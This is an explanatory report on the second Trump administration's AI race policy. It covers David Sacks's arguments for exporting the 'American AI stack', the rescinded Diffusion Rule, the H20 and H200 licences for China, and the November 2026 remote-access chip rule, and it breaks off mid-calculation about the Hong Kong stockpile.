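# David Sacks and Trump administration officials on energy, chip exports and the AI race

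## Who shapes the administration's AI race policy, and what did they inherit?

Officials of the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, describe artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. They argue that the United States wins by building data centres fast, generating more electricity to run them, and selling American technology to so many countries that it becomes the world's default. The best-known advocate of this view is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose as White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024.

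Much of the policy concerns chips and electricity. Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors, most of them designed by the American firm Nvidia. They install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The resulting processing power is called compute. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet match Nvidia's best products, so Washington can partly control how much compute other countries have by deciding who may buy American-designed chips.

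### The officials

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. As White House AI and crypto czar, he argued for and coordinated policies but did not issue licences or sign rules. He was a special government employee, a status that limits work to 130 days a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*.

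Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar in the last week of March 2026. On 25 March, Trump appointed the first members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Sacks became its co-chair alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that an administration official had confirmed Sacks was no longer czar, having used up his 130 days. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented the same move as an expansion of his role. The move did widen his subject matter, but PCAST's job is to advise the president and make recommendations (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026).

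David Sacks remained influential after he no longer held the title of AI czar. In September 2026, CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became AI czar on 4 October. He leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). The force's name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official usage, which is why recent federal rules refer to "SI chips".

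Sacks's personal finances have been disputed throughout. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive AI and crypto investments. When he took the job, Bloomberg Government noted that he did not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect them. Sacks rejects the charge, and when *The New York Times* published a similar one in November 2025, he replied that he had already debunked its accusations in detail.

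The Commerce Department, led by Secretary Howard Lutnick, has formal power over chip exports. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has led its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. Lutnick was still in office on 3 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

By then Commerce was openly quarrelling with the Treasury over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Commerce investigators had begun examining the company in 2024 because they suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Treasury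 Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television on 13 November 2026 that his department, along with State, Defense and the US Trade Representative, had for months wanted Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce was in charge of the matter. Commerce maintains that it acted "strictly by the book".

Two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a tighter chip rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), opens by describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation, and it suggests that by late 2026 the organisation chart was a poor guide to who decided chip policy. Commerce still issued the rules, but Bessent and the president's security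 staff had drafted the most important one of the year.

Two other cabinet members handle the energy side. Chris Wright, who had run an oilfield services company, became Energy Secretary in February 2025 and can order power plants to keep operating in an emergency. Doug Burgum, a former governor of North Dakota, became Interior Secretary the same month. His department leases federal land for drilling, mining and power generation, and Trump also made him chair of a council on "energy dominance".

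### Sacks's formula and his estimates of the lead

Sacks sums up the strategy in four terms: pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export. Pro-innovation means few legal restrictions on AI developers, including any from individual states. Pro-infrastructure means building data centres and issuing their permits quickly, and pro-energy means supplying them with electricity. The export policy breaks most sharply with the previous administration, because it treats foreign sales of American chips as a way to beat China, whereas Biden's officials worried about where the chips would end up.

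Sacks has most clearly defined winning the AI race in terms of market share. In a June 2025 Bloomberg interview, reported in Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he imagined Americans looking back on overly strict export rules and finding the Chinese company Huawei everywhere in a market the United States used to have to itself. He pictured them asking, "Why didn’t we take advantage of that and lock it in?" In the same interview he said that the leading American chip should not go to China, though the administration later approved sales of the H200 chip there.

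At an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington in June 2025, Sacks said that China was not years behind the United States in AI: "Maybe they're three to six months." The White House then clarified that he meant AI models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and not chips, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*.

Sacks gave a longer estimate for chips, telling Bloomberg that Huawei was at most two years behind, and he blamed strict American export rules for helping it get that close. That figure compares the design of Huawei's best processor with that of the best American one. It leaves out how many processors Huawei can make, which matters at least as much for filling a data centre. A May 2025 analysis by the law firm Steptoe put China's most advanced chip four years behind and its total compute at about a tenth of the American level. If that is closer to the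 truth, the controls had held China back more than Sacks acknowledged.

In June 2026, Sacks warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). He was describing AI in general, so the figure is only loosely comparable with his 2025 estimate, which was about models. If he meant models again, his estimate of the lead had grown by about three months. In July, however, he voiced alarm at Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

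His conclusion has changed less than the estimates of the lead, and it does not depend much on whether the lead is three months or nine. At the 2025 summit he worried that fear of AI would cripple progress. In January 2026 he said that the country could lose the race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In June 2026 he again named regulation as the danger.

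The two yardsticks can also conflict. Selling chips abroad raises the American share of the market, but it can shorten the American lead in models if the chips reach Chinese developers, directly or through a third country. Whether a sale helps win the race depends on which yardstick matters more, and most of the disagreement over exports is about that choice.

### How a chip licence works

An exporter first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to fall under BIS's controls, then checks the destination and the buyer. Both the buyer's address and the country where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters matter, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence just as its parent in Beijing does. This requirement applies to Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", the government's list of places under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

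If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies to that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve the sale. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the application on its merits and may attach conditions. An administration can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips, by moving a country or product from one policy to the other.

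BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H200 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which bit length its maker quotes. The H200 performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, about 989.5 trillion, but 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that relies on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS does not count it.

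Since 2023 the main threshold for export controls on chips has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance for their size. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The H20, which Nvidia weakened in order to sell it in China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so the H200 scores the same as Nvidia's older H100 despite having considerably more and faster memory, which helps when running large models.

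### The rules the administration inherited

In October 2022, the Biden administration began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It then expanded the controls several times. In December 2024, Steptoe notes, it extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Chinese buyers responded to the expansions by setting up subsidiaries, buying through third countries and stockpiling before new rules took effect. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that up to 12,500 chips a year evaded the controls, and adds that the true number may be far higher.

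Diversion is the movement of chips to buyers who may not lawfully have them. It was the main reason the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, in its last week in January 2025. Earlier controls had centred on China and a limited group of other countries. The new rule covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier contained 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy almost freely. The bottom tier contained the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, which still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same category as Yemen. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that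 this tier also included Poland and the Baltic states, despite their strong support for American security policy.

Each middle-tier country could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalent chips through 2027. The rule expressed this cap as about 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), with each H100 counting for 15,832. An agreement between governments could double the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards it. A middle-tier company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027.

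Fifty thousand H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. A cap set in total processing performance (TPP) allows fewer chips as each chip improves. CSIS calculated that the same allowance covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s, and that the number would probably halve again by 2027.

An American cloud company with general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and three quarters in top-tier countries, with no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most powerful closed models. Otherwise a company could have trained a model in a permitted data centre and sent the weights to China.

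The stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the AI frontier, a gap Steptoe puts at twelve months or more. Because American officials could not inspect every data centre in the world, the caps were also meant to leave fewer spare chips in circulation and steer large purchases towards companies that would accept audits. The rule's defenders added that it would change little in practice, since more than three quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the top-tier countries.

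CSIS found this last point unpersuasive. Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026, and telling such a country that it would probably never lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try. CSIS expected middle-tier governments to look for suppliers outside American control, and the exemption for openly published models gave them a reason to turn to open-source AI, where China was strong. But the caps were aimed at a real problem, because Chinese companies were renting much of Malaysia's new capacity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

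The rule would have benefited buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, by giving them a defined allowance and a route to a larger one. None of them got to use it because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the rule. The regulations stayed in place, unenforced, until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

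## Why export American AI systems, and what replaced the Diffusion Rule?

Sacks wanted the Diffusion Rule gone because he thought it stopped willing customers from buying American technology. "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go," he posted on 8 May 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security commentary *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). A few days later he told a Saudi-American investment forum that the rule, which was intended to restrict the spread of American technology, had done so all over the world.

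### Sacks's case for selling the stack

The "American AI stack" is officials' term for the full set of US products behind AI, from chips and servers to cloud services, models and applications. Sacks's case for exporting it starts with the developers who build on it. Nvidia's chips run programs through its own software layer, CUDA. A firm that has spent years tuning code for CUDA would have to rework much of it to move to Huawei's Ascend chips, so a country's first large purchase tends to determine what it buys next. The supplier's lead then reinforces itself, because more customers attract more developers, who write better tools, and the sales pay for the next generation of chips.

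On this reasoning, the United States loses more than revenue when it refuses a sale, because the customer goes to Huawei, its engineers learn Huawei's tools, and the same feedback starts to benefit China. But at the Amazon Web Services summit in June 2025, Sacks said that national security required some export controls and that advanced semiconductors should stay out of adversaries' hands, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025). He thinks the United States can sell widely and still check where its chips are.

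The lock-in is real for chips but much weaker for the rest of the stack. A data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur can buy Nvidia hardware and run an openly published Chinese model on it. Many developers also work in frameworks such as PyTorch, which hide most of the differences between chips. A country can therefore keep buying Nvidia chips without paying for any American AI models, which fits poorly with a strategy that defines winning as market share.

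The claim that sales pay for the next lead depends on Nvidia having spare chips to sell. When supply is short, Nvidia loses little revenue from a refused export, because another buyer takes the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, had reportedly sold out its most advanced production through 2028 as of mid-2026. Part of the argument for exports still holds in a shortage, because foreign developers learn CUDA only if somebody sells them the hardware.

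Huawei could not have taken over the market in 2025. CSIS judged early that year that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. A customer whom Washington turned away would probably have had to wait. Sacks's argument is stronger over the longer run, because Huawei's chip shortage will not last forever and buyers will remember being refused.

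The administration also intervened directly in that contest. Alongside its May 2025 announcement on the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets the guidance as effectively banning anyone, American or foreign, from using, selling, financing or servicing the chips.

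Sacks was most dismissive about smuggling. At the June summit, he said people talk about chips as if they "could be smuggled in the back of a briefcase". He said they sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and that it is very easy to check they are where they should be (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). That describes Nvidia's largest systems, but the H200 also comes in eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms and as a single card that would fit in a briefcase.

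In December 2025 the Justice Department arrested two men in an investigation of a Houston-based ring that allegedly sent H200s and other chips to Chinese firms, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls. Counting racks also doesn't show who is using them, and that limit matters more than the racks' weight. Chinese companies can rent the same chips over a network, and until November 2026 American export rules generally let them.

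### How the Diffusion Rule ended

BIS wrote in a document dated 12 May 2025 that it had "initiated" the rescission of the Diffusion Rule, and on a web page of 13 May that it had "announced" the rescission. Either way, it told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement.

Commerce later said it had only begun rescinding the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO accepted that account but rejected the department's claim that not enforcing the rule in the meantime was a matter of internal discretion. Because Commerce had lifted legal duties from every exporter at once, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to both houses of Congress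 before it could take effect.

BIS did not replace the Diffusion Rule with the "more streamlined framework" it had planned for the secure deployment of American AI abroad. It sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission, in a rule meant mainly to tighten controls. The new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept its worldwide reach over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

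### The Gulf agreements and the exports programme

The administration first replaced country caps with deals between governments. It announced the largest during Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the same week BIS dropped the rule. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, agreed to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as a first instalment. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Sacks helped negotiate these deals.

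The chips still needed licences. The Biden administration had imposed that requirement on the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared the chips would be diverted to China (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

That is well above the Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country, which was about 13,000 GB300s through 2027 by CSIS's conversion. But 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 134,000 H100s, which is within the range of the separate allowance the rule offered to companies with strict security. The Gulf companies therefore got about what the Biden rule could have given them if they had qualified. The larger change was that officials now settled the terms deal by deal instead of applying a published standard.

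The White House made exporting AI a general policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's international chapter recommended selling the full American AI stack to allies and exploring features that would let officials verify a chip's location. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification was already very easy. The day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, companies form consortia and offer packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. US officials then present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as standing offers, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*.

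Commerce announced the call for proposals on 16 March 2026 and accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). It received 78, the International Trade Administration (2026) reported in July. In mid-November it chose a first batch of 33, whose members get priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Companies could apply for support with specific foreign deals only from 30 November (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). Sixteen months into the programme, it was too early to look for systems it had put into service abroad.

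The exports program may also subsidise deals that would happen without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using it for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway" and urged officials to treat it as economic statecraft. Salesforce's presence gives that objection some force, since the company already sells business software all over the world without diplomatic help.

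Foreign buyers also need to believe that the supply will last. In 2026 foreign users briefly faced curbs on access to models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Such curbs make an American stack harder to sell. A country keeps the chips it buys, but a customer who uses a model over the internet can lose access overnight. Nobody can withdraw an openly published Chinese model once a customer has downloaded it. Sacks counts foreign dependence on American technology as an American advantage, but it gives buyers a reason to keep a second supplier.

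### Did the suspension let Chinese firms buy without a licence?

FDD wrote in July 2026 that Commerce had "belatedly acknowledged" in May that suspending the Diffusion Rule let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year. The Commerce document in question, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, contains no such acknowledgement.

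The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023. The confusion arose because the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement had gone too, which would have let those subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips freely. A year later, BIS answered that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied throughout.

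Some evidence supports that position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad, which would have been pointless if those firms needed no licence. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the May guidance was more a clarification than a new curb, though Beijing criticised it.

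But less than three weeks before the guidance, GAO had described a "blanket non-enforcement policy" towards the rule, and a compliance lawyer could easily have read it the same way. BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, which makes most sense if some had bought them in good faith without a licence. Trump officials spent the following week arguing over whether they had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays Bloomberg reporting. Tech Times says the gap lasted eighteen months, but May 2025 to May 2026 is twelve.

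Nobody has established how many chips went through. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the number unclear, while Tom's Hardware reported a claim of hundreds of thousands. FDD overstates what Commerce admitted, but it is probably right that some exporters acted for a year as if the requirement had lapsed, and BIS had given them reason to.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

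Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the quarrel between Commerce and the Treasury, is a practical test of Sacks's confidence in verification. Besides allegedly diverting chips, it rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. In June 2025, the month Sacks made his remarks about two-ton racks, Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected its sites and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to run it. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. Singapore has since confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through its port to Malaysia. Yet ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that, seventeen months after the inspections, the Commerce and Justice departments were still referring to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

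Finding a suspicious buyer also achieves little if officials hesitate to act. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

Renting chips to Chinese customers had been lawful for a long time. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed the view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The House had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows the old exemption by regulating the chips inside the data centre. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a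 data centre, wherever located, that will give significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. With each H200 counting for 15,832, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

The threshold of 758 H200s equates to about a megawatt at full load in eight-chip servers. ByteDance's expected leases in Malaysia are hundreds of times that size, so the threshold is low enough to catch any large Chinese tenant. A tenant with 757 H200s could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, whose arithmetic speed matches the H200's. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips across several sites that they run as a single linked system,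 because BIS adds those sites together.

Above the threshold, BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese rentals outright. It exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, and ByteDance may be able to keep some of its Malaysian computing under this exemption. An operator that begins serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called BIS's statements about the legality of such past arrangements contestable, so the deadline may well lead to disputes.

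The rule's other main control requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a Malaysian data centre more easily than a Malaysian company can. The new rule is stricter for small local buyers than the one it replaced, which exempted modest orders from licensing.

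Singapore has particular reason to be confused. In December 2025, it attended the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the State Department announced new initiatives to expand the group. Five months later, Commerce published a list of diversion risks that included Singapore, in the same week that it chose its 33 export consortia.

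BIS startled specialists by saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The contents were less surprising, because the Carnegie Endowment had predicted in May 2025 that the administration would repeal the Diffusion Rule, keep the older controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and add new ones for smuggling hotspots such as Malaysia and Thailand. Carnegie also warned that officials might find they had "moved, rather than solved" the problem, because smugglers can set up in another country. BIS has allowed for that by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

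## Why were H20 and H200 sales to China allowed, and what came of them?

While officials argued over chips that reached China through Singapore and Malaysia, the administration was also licensing sales to China itself, which it had at first restricted. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, because it feared the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, with a total processing performance (TPP) only about half the main threshold for controls, but its memory is faster than that of the much more powerful H100.

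The restriction on H20 sales to China cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology-policy institute. ITIF agreed that China's military should not get advanced chips but thought that blocking the H20 went too far. It argued that the loss of supply would push China to build its own chip industry faster.

### From restriction to revenue share

The administration reversed itself three months later. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes this as a quiet change of policy. Sacks defended the decision by calling the H20 a "deprecated chip". He said selling it would stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself and using the profits to compete abroad.

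Lutnick was blunter, telling CNBC that the United States was offering China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to sell enough of them to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also tied the H20 sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
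| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

"Deprecated" fairly describes the H20's arithmetic performance. Analysts commonly credit Huawei's Ascend 910C with a TPP of around 12,800, more than five times the H20's. But much of inference, the work of running a model after training, depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, made this point to Lutnick and said that the April ban had been right. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term also wrote to Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025).

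In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. The deal was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation.

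The H20 sales brought in little money. Nvidia sold about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged firms from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's televised "addicted" remark had insulted Chinese leaders and hardened their position.

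### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due to follow them. The same day, the Justice Department announced its case against the Houston smuggling ring, and prosecutors described the H200 as a military concern.

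Sacks had said in June that the leading American chip should not go to China. The H200 decision was technically consistent with that, since a Blackwell B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP. His July defence of the H20 applies less well to the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The H200 also outscores the Ascend 910C, so China was now getting a better chip than its own industry could make.

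The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example alongside the H200, so BIS appears to have set them to fit chips it had already chosen.

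To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that chip factories will not divert capacity from them to serve China. It must also keep within a cap. For each model:

TPP exported to China and Macau ÷ TPP shipped to US customers ≤ 0.5

The cap compares the TPP of a chip model shipped to China with the TPP of the same model shipped in the US, so the TPP per chip cancels out and the exporter may send China one chip for every two it has shipped at home. The American total runs from the product's launch, so Nvidia got credit for all the H200s it had delivered there in 2024 and 2025. The cap was therefore generous from the first day, and it did not limit how much compute China could acquire overall.

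Military users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its cloud customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud provider needs BIS's approval to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone it has not disclosed. Most of this information comes from the buyer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but the rule does not require Chinese data centres to admit inspectors.

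An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test each shipment before it leaves the country, but it may test only a sample of the chips. Testing would reveal whether a chip is more powerful than labeled, but not who will use it in China.

Washington collects the 25 percent through a tariff, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains; the rule does not mention it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and direct shipments from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the 25 percent tariff, have them tested and then export them. This avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports. But the tariff applies to the declared import value, so the government may receive less than a quarter of the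 sale price.

### Licences and deliveries

BIS approved far more chips than China received. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the results public on 19 November 2026, using a power in the 2018 law to release licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential.

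BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the roughly 3.44 million that companies had requested. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables of approvals are dated 11 May 2026 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia's approved buyers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (75,000 chips each), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). AMD had four approvals for 75,000 chips each, covering subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent as well as DiDi and Kuaishou.

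Subtracting AMD's 300,000 leaves 579,868 Nvidia chips. If all were H200s, that is nearly twelve times the Diffusion Rule's national cap on imports through 2027 for a middle-tier country such as Poland. To stay within the 50 percent limit, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 1.16 million H200s to American customers first.

By late February 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). A month later ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

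Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company during Jensen Huang's brief resignation as chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

### Can the Hong Kong stockpile be reconciled with the licences?

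Eleven days before Kress spoke, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). That is about 20,000 more than the total number of Nvidia chips BIS had approved by 11 May. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips needed licences to be shipped there.

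The small difference may arise because the 600,000 figure is a round number from two anonymous people, or because BIS approved more sales after the tables end. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that licensed access was expanding to a broader group of buyers. Later approvals are therefore a plausible explanation, but an unproven one, because nobody has published those licences.

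Nvidia's revenue is harder to square with the stockpile:

$2.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

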